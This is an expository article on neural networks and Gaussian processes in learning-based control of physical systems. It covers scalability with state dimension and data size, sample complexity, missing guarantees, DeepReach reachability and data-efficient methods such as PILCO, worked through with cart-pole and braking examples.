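# Neural Networks in Control: Scalability, Data Needs, Missing Guarantees and Probabilistic Verification After Training

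## Learning to control a system from data

In learning-based control, engineers use data to find the equations that describe a machine, the rule that steers it, or both, instead of writing them by hand. Researchers have applied it to drone racing, walking robots, process control and power electronics. Many choose neural networks because these remain usable when a machine has many state variables and the dataset is large. The usual alternative is the Gaussian process, a statistical method that becomes computationally demanding as data accumulate but gives an uncertainty for every prediction.

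*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, October 2026) compares ten families of methods by what each one learns, what an engineer must know beforehand, and which guarantees follow. The tutorial marks the tenth year of the sessions on learning-based control at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, which its lead authors organize. Those sessions accepted 182 papers between 2016 and 2025. The tutorial takes a control theorist's view of machine learning, with provable stability and safety as the standard.

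### State, policy and closed loop

Take a cart on a rail with a pole hinged to its top. Four numbers describe it at any moment: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. These numbers are the state x, and their count is the dimension d, here 4. The force that the motor applies to the cart is the input u. The dynamics f turn the present state and input into the next state:

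x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here k counts time steps, and w is a disturbance such as a gust of air or uneven friction. A policy, or controller, is a rule π that turns the current state into an input, u(k) = π(x(k)). Once the policy drives the motor, the system runs in closed loop:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w(k))

The state now depends on the policy's own earlier outputs. A controller that pushes the cart slightly too hard changes the state from which it must compute its next push, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph does not affect the next one. The controller's small errors may cancel or build up, and the average error on a dataset does not show which will happen.

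The task is expressed as a cost J that the policy should make small, such as the pole's deviation from upright plus the control effort. Limits, such as the length of the cart's rail and the motor's maximum force, are written as constraints g(x, u) ≤ 0. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) distinguishes three strengths of constraint. A hard constraint holds at every time step. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least a chosen probability, and becomes a hard one when that probability is 1. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the cost, so an optimizer may violate it if doing so lowers the total cost. In practice, engineers mix these types, often with hard constraints on the input and soft ones on the state.

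Any of f, J and g may be partly or wholly unknown. The engineer instead has data, typically n recorded triples of state, input and next state.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) picks each input by planning. At every time step an optimizer takes the measured state and a model f̂ of the dynamics, and searches for the inputs û(0), …, û(T−1) that solve

minimize F(x̂(T)) + Σ ℓ(x̂(i), û(i)), summed over i = 0, …, T−1,

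subject to x̂(0) = x(k), x̂(i+1) = f̂(x̂(i), û(i)), and the constraints g.

The function ℓ is the cost of one step. The terminal cost F, often together with a constraint on the last state, represents everything after the horizon T. The controller applies only the first input, measures the resulting state, and solves the problem again. With 40 steps of 0.05 seconds, a cart-pole controller would plan two seconds ahead, use the first 0.05 seconds of the plan and discard the rest. Replanning lets the controller use measurements to correct for the model's errors, though the usual form of MPC plans as if there were no disturbance.

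Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, write that MPC has a strong theory of stability and handles constraints naturally. But it requires heavy computation during operation because it solves a new optimization problem at every time step, and the common solvers also need a model whose derivatives they can compute.

### What a network can learn

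A network can learn the dynamics by learning to predict the next state from the current state and input. An MPC can then plan with the network in place of f̂. Engineers who already have a physical model often train the network only on the difference between that model's predictions and the measurements.

A network can also be the policy. One way to train it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the learner tries inputs, observes the resulting states and rewards, and adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards

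E[Σ γᵏ r(x(k), u(k))],

where r is the reward for one step and the discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this on the cart and pole. Their program can push left, push right or do nothing, and a network estimates the future reward of each option. The reward is highest when the pole stands upright and turns slowly while the cart stays near the middle. During training the program sometimes picks an option at random, since otherwise it might never discover a better one. After a large number of attempts it swings the pole up and balances it, but performance fluctuates on the way and at times gets worse. The reward encourages the program to keep the cart within bounds, but does not enforce it.

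The other way to obtain a policy is to imitate an expert. In approximate MPC, the expert is an MPC whose optimization problem engineers solve offline for many sampled states. They store the resulting inputs and train a fast function, often a neural network, to reproduce them. This function computes an input in constant time, which is its main attraction on small processors. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) gives a condition under which the copy keeps the system stable and in states where the MPC problem still has a solution. The copy's input must lie within a fixed distance of the MPC's input at every state in the region of interest, and the MPC must tolerate input errors of that size. Ordinary training measures the error only at the sampled states. Earlier work therefore checked the bound after training, whereas this paper designs the training so that the bound holds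 throughout the region under its assumptions.

The remaining use is less obvious. A network can learn a value function that marks which states are safe. Satisfying the constraints now is not enough, because some states satisfy them and still lead unavoidably to a violation. Leave out the pole and suppose the cart moves at speed v towards the end of its rail, a distance s away, and can brake at no more than a. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the function

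V(s, v) = s − v²/(2a)

is the margin that remains under the best possible braking. With a = 5 m/s² and half a metre of rail left, a cart at 2 m/s stops with 0.1 m to spare. At 2.5 m/s, V is −0.125 m: the cart is still on the rail and no controller can keep it there.

For most systems, V is not so easy to write down. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it numerically by working backwards from the states that violate the constraints, usually on a grid, where the computation grows exponentially with d. DeepReach, a program that Schoellig and colleagues list among the available tools, replaces the grid with a neural network and so can handle systems with more state variables. However, the network only approximates V. If it puts V slightly above zero where the true value is slightly below, it marks as safe a state from which the system cannot avoid violating the constraints.

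### Feedforward networks and how they train

The networks in these roles are often feedforward networks, which alternate linear maps with a fixed nonlinear function. For a dynamics model, let z be the state and the input stacked into one vector. With two hidden layers,

h₁ = act(W₀z + b₀), h₂ = act(W₁h₁ + b₁), f̂(z) = W₂h₂ + b₂.

The matrices W and vectors b contain the parameters, and act is a function applied to each number separately, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. For the cart and pole, z has five entries and the output has four. With 64 units in each hidden layer, the network has 4,804 parameters.

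Training searches for the parameters that minimize the mean squared error over the n training points,

(1/n) Σ ‖xⱼ⁺ − f̂(zⱼ)‖²,

where xⱼ⁺ is the state that followed zⱼ in the data. There is no closed-form solution, so a gradient method changes the parameters step by step. A policy that imitates an MPC can train in the same way, with the MPC's input as the target.

A small value of this sum means that the predictions were good on average at the recorded points, but it does not limit the error between those points. The network also does not indicate how far each prediction can be trusted. There are ways to estimate this uncertainty, such as training several networks and comparing their predictions, but Schoellig and colleagues still call reliable uncertainty for networks a non-trivial problem.

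### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel κ(z, z′), which measures how similar two inputs are, and the method treats the function values at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian with covariances given by κ. Let y hold the n measured outputs, K the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, c(z) the kernel values between a new input z and each training input, and σ² the variance of the measurement noise. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction and its variance are

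μ(z) = c(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(z) = κ(z, z) − c(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(z).

Both follow exactly from the assumptions, with no iterative training once the kernel is fixed. A GP outputs a single number, so *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown systems* (2025) uses one GP for each component of the state. The cart and pole would need four GPs.

An example with a single training point shows how the formulas behave. It uses the common kernel κ(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2λ²)), in which the length scale λ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The noise variance is 0.01 and the measured output is 1. At the training input, the GP predicts 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. One length scale away, it predicts 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Three length scales away, it predicts 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.00, which is almost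 the same as its prediction with no data. So the GP becomes less certain farther from its data, which an ordinary network does not do.

The kernel encodes the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs, and it sets in advance how fast the function may vary, by how much, and whether it repeats. The formula for s² does not contain y, so for a given kernel, the stated uncertainty depends on where the measurements lie and stays the same however badly the outputs fit. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car on bumpy ground, fitting a GP to noisy measurements of terrain height that leave a gap. With well-tuned settings, the GP's uncertainty grows over the gap, as it should. With the wrong settings, its predictions are inaccurate and its stated uncertainty is too small. Turning the variance into a proven error bound requires further assumptions about the true function.

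### The comparison and its four claims

The table lists the five families most directly relevant to networks and GPs. Its entries condense much longer ones by Schoellig and colleagues.

| Method | What it learns | Use of data | Estimate of error | Guarantee in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network model | Parameters of a dynamics model | Gradient training on recorded states and inputs | Bounds from the network's regularity; sometimes an approximate uncertainty | Stability, if limits on the network's sensitivity hold |
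| Gaussian process model | Distribution over dynamics functions | Closed-form fit to recorded states and inputs | Probabilistic bounds from the fitted distribution | Constraints hold with a chosen probability; stability or worst-case safety under added conditions |
| Model-free RL | Policy, value of actions, or both | Trial and error on a simulator or machine ("data hungry"), or a fixed dataset | No explicit estimate | None intrinsic |
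| Model-based RL | Dynamics model, plus policy or value of actions | Extra practice on the learned model; typically fewer samples than model-free RL | Uncertainty of the learned model | Safety through added mathematical conditions or safety filters |
| Imitation and approximate MPC | Policy | Examples from a human or an MPC | Distance between copy and expert | Constraints hold despite the error, through safety margins or correction of the input |

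The common view of neural networks in control contains four claims, and they need testing one at a time:

1. Networks scale better than the alternatives as d and n grow.
2. Networks need more data.
3. Networks come without formal guarantees, that is, without statements about behaviour proved from listed assumptions.
4. A probabilistic test after training supplies part of what is missing.

The claim about scale is the reason for using networks. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021), a tutorial, lists high dimension, nonlinearity and uncertainty among the features of real environments that make learned methods attractive. But d and n are separate quantities, and a method may handle one well and the other badly.

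In their table, Schoellig and colleagues describe model-free RL, but not neural-network models, as "data hungry", so the phrase applies to learning by trial and error at least as much as to networks. Reiter and colleagues likewise observe that engineers use MPC where measurements are scarce and expensive, and RL where they can generate plenty. Neither comparison tests a network against a GP on the same task. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) surveys networks trained as certificates, which are functions whose properties prove that a system is stable or safe, and finds that knowledge of how much data these networks need rests largely on intuition and experience rather than theory.

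The claim about guarantees also looks too broad. "None intrinsic" is the entry for model-free RL alone, while the row for neural-network models does list guarantees, subject to conditions that must be established. Brunke and colleagues similarly describe RL as adapting easily to new situations but giving up formal guarantees. The conditions are difficult to establish for a trained network, especially in closed loop, where its outputs feed back into its inputs. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) reports that existing verification tools do not scale to networks with thousands of inputs, such as those that read camera images, and settles for a guarantee that holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

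The claim about testing relies on accepting high confidence instead of certainty. In the simplest test, engineers finish the controller, draw new random starting states, and run the closed loop once from each. Each run is called a rollout. From the share of rollouts that fail, engineers estimate an upper limit on how often the controller can plausibly fail on new starting states from the same source. Checking a finished controller without relying on how it was trained is called a-posteriori verification.

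*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also uses random samples. It compares two ways of obtaining certificates for networks. One divides the state space into cells and bounds the network on each. The other starts from trained networks and imposes the conditions only at randomly sampled states. Sampling scales better, but its guarantee is weaker. With high confidence, the conditions fail on at most a small share of states.

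## Scalability: what stays cheap as states and data grow

The claim that neural networks scale well can mean that computation stays manageable as the machine gains state variables, as the dataset gains training points, or at run time, when the next input is due within milliseconds. The alternatives to networks have different limits. A grid needs no training data but becomes impossibly large after a few state variables. The computation for a Gaussian process hardly depends on the number of state variables but rises steeply with the number of data points. MPC can handle many state variables and data points but needs a lot of computation at run time.

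### Grids and the number of state variables

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a reachable tube, the set of starting states from which a system reaches a given target set within a time limit. In safety problems, the target set consists of the states that violate the constraints, so the tube contains every state from which the worst disturbance can force a violation within that time, whatever the controller does. The usual solvers store the safety margin V on a grid, which holds 100ᵈ values for d state variables at 100 points per axis. Four state variables need 10⁸ values, or 400 MB at 4 bytes each. Five need 10¹⁰ values (40 GB), and nine need 10¹⁸ (4 million terabytes).

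Computing time grows even faster than memory because a finer grid also forces the solver to take shorter time steps. In four dimensions, doubling the number of points per axis multiplies the memory by 16 and the computing time by about 32. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions.

Better hardware and code have moved this limit very little. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, needed about a minute on a laptop to solve a pendulum problem with two state variables on a grid of 101 by 201 points. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a different two-dimensional problem, with 40,000 points, in 7 milliseconds on a workstation GPU. That is nearly 9,000 times faster, but adding two state variables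 at 100 points per axis would multiply the number of grid points by 10,000, slightly more than cancelling the gain. Computation time also grew quickly in their four-dimensional pursuit game, which took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51, or 13.5 times as long for 7.3 times as many points. Only the coarser grid is fast enough for a controller that runs 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen write that they "only move the constants". Even at 31 points per axis, a nine-dimensional grid would take up 106 terabytes.

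If the dynamics split into parts that do not influence each other, Chen and Tomlin can solve each part separately and reconstruct the full solution exactly. Six state variables that form three independent pairs then need 3 × 10⁴ grid values instead of 10¹². Most machines do not split this way, and solving their parts separately can miss dangerous states. For example, with one pursuing vehicle and two evading ones, engineers can compute the unsafe states for each pair of vehicles and combine the results. But no pairwise computation can detect that an evader may hit the other evader while escaping the pursuer.

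### DeepReach: training on the equation itself

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) solved that three-vehicle problem, which has nine state variables, without splitting it. It replaces the grid with a neural network that takes the state and time as inputs. DeepReach trains the network using only the equation that V must satisfy, because correct values of V would have to come from the grid the network is meant to replace.

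Let q(x) be the distance from the state x to the nearest constraint violation, negative for states that already violate a constraint. V(x, t) is the smallest q that the system meets between time t and the end time T when the controller does its best and the disturbance its worst. It satisfies

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, q(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = q(x),

where H = max over u, min over w of ∇V · ẋ.

Here ẋ is the state's rate of change, which depends on the input u and the disturbance w. The product ∇V · ẋ is the margin's rate of change as the system moves. The left-hand side of the equation is the residual, which is zero for the true V.

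The residual can be checked by hand for the braking cart. The cart's distance s to the end of the rail changes at the rate −v, and the motor can change its speed v at any rate between −a and a. The margin V = s − v²/(2a) has the gradient (1, −v/a), so full braking gives H = −v + v = 0. If the horizon is long enough for the cart to stop, V does not change with time, and q(x) = s is never below V, so the residual is zero. Suppose a half-trained network instead outputs s − v²/(4a), as if the cart could stop in half the distance. Then H = −v + v/2 = −v/2, and at 2 m/s the residual is −1. The residual reveals the error without using the true stopping distance.

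The training loss is the average size of the residual at randomly sampled states and times, plus a penalty for missing the condition at time T. Without that penalty, training could produce a constant below q, which also makes the residual zero. Bansal and Tomlin first train on the end time alone, then extend the time range backwards step by step. They use sine activations because the loss contains derivatives of the network. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its derivative is piecewise constant. In their tests, networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid had squared errors about ten times as large as those with sine.

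All four problems used the same kind of network, with three layers of 512 units. The last column shows the memory needed for a grid with 100 points per axis, at 4 bytes per value.

| Problem | d | Training iterations | Training time | Grid memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative position and heading | 3 | 110,000 | 16 hours | 4 MB |
| The same two vehicles, separate coordinates | 6 | 110,000 | 17 hours | 4 TB |
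| Three vehicles | 9 | 160,000 | 20 hours | 4 million TB |
| Two cars passing a stranded one | 10 | 160,000 | 25 hours | 400 million TB |

In each row, an iteration takes roughly half a second. The network has about half a million parameters, which fit into 2 MB, and each further state variable adds only 512 parameters. The complexity of V determines how large the network must be and how long it must train, and a function with many folds and sharp edges needs more of both. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes DeepReach's computational requirements in the same terms.

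But the step from three to six dimensions is an easy test, because both rows describe the same game and the six-dimensional V is the three-dimensional one written in more coordinates. It shows that extra coordinates require little extra computation when they add no complexity. The rows with nine and ten dimensions are better evidence, though Bansal and Tomlin do not expect their method to avoid the exponential growth in general. They suspect that the value functions of many common robots have a simpler structure than one would expect from their dimension.

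In three dimensions, the grid is clearly the better choice. Weekly and Bayen solved the same pursuit game, with different speeds and distances, in a tenth of a second on a grid of 101 points per axis. DeepReach took 16 hours, and although that was in 2020 on older hardware, no plausible speed-up would close the gap.

The computation per iteration also depends on whether there is a formula for H. There is one when the input and the disturbance enter the dynamics linearly, as they do in most mechanical systems. Otherwise, the program must solve a small optimization problem for every sampled state. DeepReach samples about 65,000 states in each of its 100,000 main iterations, or 6.5 billion in all. Solving these problems one after another, at one millisecond each, would take 75 days. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) calls this computational burden an open challenge.

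Recent work has gone well beyond ten dimensions, mostly by changing how the network is trained. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) reports that standard DeepReach training fails on a spacecraft docking problem. Over most of the state space the loss gives almost no gradient, and errors near the end time carry over into earlier times. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) avoid spatial derivatives. For each component of the input and the disturbance, they simulate one time step with the component at its upper limit and one at its lower limit, then compare the resulting values of V. This takes two network evaluations per component, however many state variables there are. Their benchmarks have up to 80 dimensions.

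### Gaussian processes and the number of training points

A GP has no grid, so adding a state variable only lengthens the vectors that the kernel compares. The heavy computation comes from the matrix K + σ²I, which has one row and one column for each training point. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) lists scalability first among the three main challenges of combining GPs with MPC.

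The usual way to solve linear systems with this matrix is Cholesky factorization, which takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations. With 100,000 training points, the matrix has 10¹⁰ entries and fills 80 GB at 8 bytes each. A cart and pole measured 20 times a second produces that many points in 83 minutes. Choosing the kernel's settings takes even more computation, because the usual criterion contains the matrix's inverse and determinant, and an optimizer must recompute both for every setting it tries. Scampicchio and colleagues describe fitting these settings on a subset of the data.

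Training a network doesn't require such a matrix. Each training point needs one forward and one backward pass, which together take about six operations per parameter, so the computation for a full pass over the data grows linearly with n. The next table compares one GP with fixed kernel settings to the 4,804-parameter model of the cart and pole, assuming 1,000 passes over the data and a computer that performs 10¹² operations per second.

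| Training points n | GP matrix | GP factorization | Network training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 MB | 0.3 milliseconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 10,000 | 800 MB | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 100,000 | 80 GB | 6 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 4 days | 29 seconds |

The growth rates matter more than the absolute times, which are optimistic because real programs rarely reach the hardware's full speed. Below about 9,000 points, the exact GP needs less computation than the network, so an engineer whose robot can collect only a few thousand measurements has no computational reason to prefer a network. The assumption of 1,000 passes also favors the network, because nobody knows in advance how many it will need. Engineers also usually train several networks before they keep one, and often train larger ones as the dataset grows.

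### Sparse, local and deep-kernel GPs

Users of kernel methods can avoid the cubic growth in computation, for example by summarizing the n training points with m inducing points, a small set of representative inputs through which all predictions pass. Computation then falls from the order of n³ to nm², and memory from n² to nm. With 100,000 training points and 500 inducing points, the large matrix shrinks from 80 GB to 400 MB, and the main computation takes a few hundredths of a second on the computer assumed above.

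The engineer loses detail, because the model smooths away variation in the true function between inducing points, even where there are plenty of measurements. The number of inducing points needed also grows quickly with the state dimension. Suppose the machine's operating region is five length scales wide in every direction and the engineer wants one inducing point per length scale. A model with five inputs then needs 3,125 inducing points, and one with ten needs almost ten million. This estimate is pessimistic because machines rarely visit the whole region, so placing inducing points along the visited trajectories can require far fewer.

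Another remedy keeps all the data but divides them among many small GPs. If 1,000 local models hold 100 points each, their matrices together fill 80 MB, and a new measurement changes only one or a few of them, which makes the method attractive for learning during operation. However, each model ignores relevant data held by the others, and predictions can jump at the borders between models unless the program blends them. Lederer (2023), in *Gaussian Processes in Control*, combines the predictions of locally active GPs and proves that error bounds for the exact GP extend to the combination under weak assumptions. Memory remains a practical limitation, and Lederer proposes separate architectures to reduce it.

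In a deep kernel, a network φ first compresses the input, perhaps from 50 numbers to 3, and an ordinary kernel then compares the results using κ(φ(z), φ(z′)). This helps when a fixed kernel measures similarity poorly, as it does for camera images. It doesn't reduce the number of data points, n, so engineers often add inducing points. It also weakens the GP's main advantage, its uncertainty estimates, because if φ maps an unfamiliar state close to a familiar one, the GP treats the two as nearly the same and assigns the unfamiliar state a small variance. Error bounds that assume the kernel was chosen before the data arrived also no longer apply directly, because the kernel is learned from the data.

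With these variants, a large dataset is no longer a decisive reason to choose a network. A sparse GP can comfortably handle 100,000 points if the function is smooth and the machine stays in a limited part of the state space. Networks still have the advantage when there are many inputs and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter.

### Cost at run time

The MPC for the cart and pole plans 40 steps ahead every 0.05 seconds. If its optimizer evaluates the model ten times for each planned step, it needs 400 predictions before the next input is due. The network model takes 4,672 multiplications per prediction, or about 1.9 million for all 400, regardless of how many measurements it was trained on. Four exact GPs with 100,000 points each require 160 million kernel values for the predictions alone. If the MPC also uses the variances, they take about 1.6 × 10¹³ multiplications, far too many for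 0.05 seconds. With 500 inducing points per GP, the variances take 400 million multiplications, which is feasible.

A safety filter checks each proposed input during operation and changes it if it could lead to a violation. Here too, the designer has a choice: the filter can look up a stored V or search for a safe backup plan at every step. On the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues found that the search required several orders of magnitude more computation than the lookup. A stored V therefore gives a fast filter if it fits into memory, and representing V with a neural network makes it small enough to fit.

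But a stored function is out of date as soon as the wind, load or obstacles differ from those assumed in training, so Bansal and Tomlin consider DeepReach suitable mainly for offline computation. Weekly and Bayen's GPU solver can recompute V while the robot moves, for systems with up to four dimensions.

### Policies for machines with many state variables

The best-known successes of networks in control are policies, not safety functions. A four-legged robot with twelve joints has 36 state variables, counting the position, orientation and velocities of its body, so a grid with only two points per axis would hold 69 billion values. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) simulated thousands of such robots at once on a single GPU. They trained a walking policy in under four minutes for flat ground and in about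 twenty for uneven terrain, and ran the result on a real robot.

A year later, *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reported that the drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift's policy is a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and about 21,000 parameters. Its 31 inputs describe the drone's estimated motion, the next gate and the previous command, and its four outputs set the thrust and the rotation rates. Training took about 100 million simulated steps and less than an hour on a workstation. To make the simulator realistic, the team also used Gaussian processes, fitted to a small amount of real flight data, to model the errors in the drone's estimate of its own state.

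Controllers have since become much larger. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) is a vision-language-action model for humanoid robots, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It has 2.2 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as Swift's policy, and takes 64 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU to compute a block of 16 actions. The network's size still fixes the amount of computation per evaluation, but that amount is no longer negligible. In 2026, Feng and colleagues trained a safety filter for a small racing car on more than 16,000 sensor readings per step, and ran it in real time on the physical car. That figure measures how much raw sensor data a network can process. The car has only a handful of state variables, so the result does not show that a reachability problem with 16,000 state variables has been solved.

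Schoellig and colleagues attribute the progress of deep reinforcement learning to good synthetic data and massively parallel computing. A simulator that runs thousands of robots at once generates training points with almost no effort, which gives a large advantage to methods whose computation grows linearly with the number of points, n. A chemical plant that yields one experiment a day cannot supply data in such quantities.

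### Cheap evaluation and accuracy

The time a network takes to compute an answer does not depend on whether the answer is right. Bansal and Tomlin compared DeepReach with a grid solution in three dimensions, and the two gave different safety results for 0.43% of the volume. They had no grid solution for nine and ten dimensions, which is the usual situation where a network is most needed. They write that the network will inevitably make prediction errors, and that this makes theoretical safety guarantees difficult. A grid solver makes errors too, but mathematicians have proved that its result converges to the true V as the grid becomes finer. No comparable rule gives the number of parameters or iterations needed to bring a network within a given distance of V, and the number of samples needed can grow quickly with the dimension.

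The training loss is a weak indicator of safety errors. *ConDR* (2026) points out that DeepReach's loss penalizes residuals of either sign equally, so the network can classify unsafe states as safe. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that uniform sampling in high dimensions puts too few points near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. A filter that intervenes only at that boundary needs V to be accurate there, and the paper's boundary tests exposed errors that volume measurements can miss.

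## Data hunger: how many samples a network needs and why

Sample complexity is the number of training points n that a method needs to reach a given accuracy. It depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about the unknown function before taking any measurements. Suppose she wants to learn the torque that gravity exerts on a pendulum at each angle. If she knows that the torque is proportional to the sine of the angle, one accurate measurement away from the vertical is enough to find the constant, and the formula then gives the torque at every angle. If she knows only that the torque varies smoothly, each measurement constrains the torque mainly at nearby angles. If she assumes nothing, no finite number of measurements determines the torque at an angle she hasn't measured.

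Prior assumptions substitute for data, so comparing how much data neural networks and Gaussian processes need largely means comparing their assumptions.

### How a kernel saves data

A Gaussian process's kernel encodes its assumptions about the function being learned. If the kernel has a period of 360 degrees, a measurement at 10 degrees applies equally at 370 degrees. An ordinary network has to learn this periodicity from examples, unless the engineer gives it the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle itself.

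The kernel also has few settings to fit. For the cart and pole, each of the four GPs has five length scales, a signal variance and a noise variance, for 28 settings in total. The network model described earlier has 4,804 parameters. Twenty seconds of data at ten measurements a second give 200 transitions, or 800 measured numbers, which is plenty for 28 settings but far fewer than the network's parameters. Counting parameters exaggerates the difference in data needs, since networks with more parameters than data often predict well. But training still has to select one of the many functions that fit the data.

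A GP's closed-form prediction averages over all functions, weighting each by how plausible it is given the kernel and the data. Its variance measures how much those functions differ. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, explain why this matters when data are scarce. Predictions over many time steps often leave the region where there are measurements. There, a single fitted function gives essentially arbitrary predictions with full confidence, and a controller that plans with them will exploit the errors.

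The kernel reduces the amount of data needed only if it suits the machine. In the example of the car on bumpy ground, where the true terrain is a cosine, Schoellig and colleagues also fitted the terrain by linear regression on a fixed set of functions. With matching periodic functions, the regression predicted the terrain reliably even across the gap in the measurements, where the well-tuned GP was uncertain. With the wrong functions, it failed in the same way as the badly tuned GP. Smooth kernels are similarly unsuited to robots that touch things. When a foot hits the ground, its velocity jumps, and the GP either blurs the jump or needs such short length scales that each measurement provides very little information.

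### The limit for smooth functions

Statisticians have worked out how much data smoothness alone can save. Suppose that the measurements are y = f(z) + noise, that the inputs z spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, and that f has s bounded derivatives. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that the best mean squared error any method can guarantee for all such functions is of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

This is the minimax rate, the smallest error achievable in the worst case. Here d is the number of state variables for a policy, or the number of state variables plus control inputs for a dynamics model.

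A simple method shows where the exponent comes from when s is 1. It divides the cube into cells with side h and predicts the average measurement in each cell. The function varies by an amount of order h within a cell, which contributes a squared error of order h². A cell contains about nhᵈ points, so after averaging, noise contributes a squared error of order 1/(nhᵈ). The two errors balance at h = n^(−1/(2+d)), which gives the minimax rate. Halving the root-mean-square error requires halving h, which creates 2ᵈ times as many cells. Each cell also needs four times as many points to halve the effect of the noise, so the total data needed grows by a factor of 2^(d+2).

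For general s the factor is 2^(2+d/s):

| Inputs d | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 | 16,384 | 256 | 32 |
| 36 | 275 billion | 1 million | 2,048 |

If 1,000 points give a 10% error in twelve dimensions, then with s = 1 a 5% error takes 16 million points. This applies to both GPs and networks. A kernel that assumes a very smooth function needs fewer points, as the right side of the table shows, but only if the function really is that smooth.

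The rate also assumes evenly spread inputs, but a running machine usually visits some states thousands of times and others never. Schoellig and colleagues note that even when the dynamics are linear, the worst-case sample complexity can be exponential. They describe active learning as one remedy, in which the engineer chooses each experiment to reduce uncertainty as much as possible.

### Structure that networks can find

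Walking policies exist for robots with 36 state variables, although going by the first column of the table, nobody could collect enough data to train one. This is possible partly because feedback corrects small errors, so a policy need not be accurate everywhere. The functions that occur in practice also have more structure than smoothness alone.

Andrew Barron described one such structure in 1993. Write f as a sum of waves, and let C be the total of their amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency:

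C = ∫ ‖ω‖ |F(ω)| dω,

where F is the Fourier transform of f. If C is finite, a network with one hidden layer of m units can approximate f with a squared error of order C²/m, whatever the dimension. A combination of m functions chosen in advance cannot in general do better than order m^(−2/d) for this class. In twelve dimensions, halving the root-mean-square error takes four times as many network units but 4,096 times as many fixed functions. The network can turn its units towards the directions in which f varies, whereas a fixed set has to cover every direction beforehand.

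Barron later accounted for the error from having only n noisy samples. The mean squared error then falls roughly as n^(−1/2), so halving the root-mean-square error takes about 16 times the data, whether the input has two dimensions or twelve. However, C can grow exponentially with d, which makes the bound depend on dimension again. The result also assumes that training finds the best network of the given size, which gradient methods do not guarantee.

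A network can also need fewer samples when the function it learns is compositional, meaning that it consists of simpler functions nested inside each other. A function of twelve variables, for example, might consist of functions with only two arguments each. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that suitably designed deep ReLU networks learn such a function at a rate that depends on its components rather than on all twelve variables, apart from logarithmic factors. If the components have s = 1, halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples instead of 16,384 times as many. The functions that describe many machines plausibly have this form, since a motor's torque depends on a few local quantities and affects the rest of the machine through a few forces.

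Finally, the data may occupy only a small part of the space. A robot that trots at a steady speed repeats nearly the same cycle, so its 36 state variables stay close to a surface of much lower dimension, and that lower dimension determines how fast the error falls as samples are added. GPs with well-chosen length scales can also benefit from this. However, the favourable rate applies only near the surface, and a push can move the robot to states where there are no data.

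Kernel methods can also exploit known structure, for example by summing kernels that each depend on two variables. The theoretical case for networks is strongest when the structure exists but the engineer can't specify it.

### Learning on hardware from a minute of data

PILCO, a program by Deisenroth and colleagues, shows how little data a GP can need. It first applies random inputs and records what happens. It then fits GPs to the change in state at each step, predicts the distribution of future states under the current policy, and adjusts the policy's parameters along the gradient of the expected cost. Once the policy stops improving on the model, PILCO tries it on the machine, adds the new data and repeats. For a simulated cart and pole, Deisenroth and colleagues supplied no knowledge of the system beyond the kernel's general assumptions and the pole's length, which they used to set the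 sampling rate and the width of the cost function.

| Task | State variables | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, simulated | 4 | 15–20 s | About 95% of test runs succeed |
| Double pendulum, simulated | 4 | 50 s | About 95% succeed |
| Unicycle, simulated | 12 | 30 s | About 93% of 1,000 runs stay upright |
| Cart and pole, real | 4 | 17.5 s | Swings up and balances |
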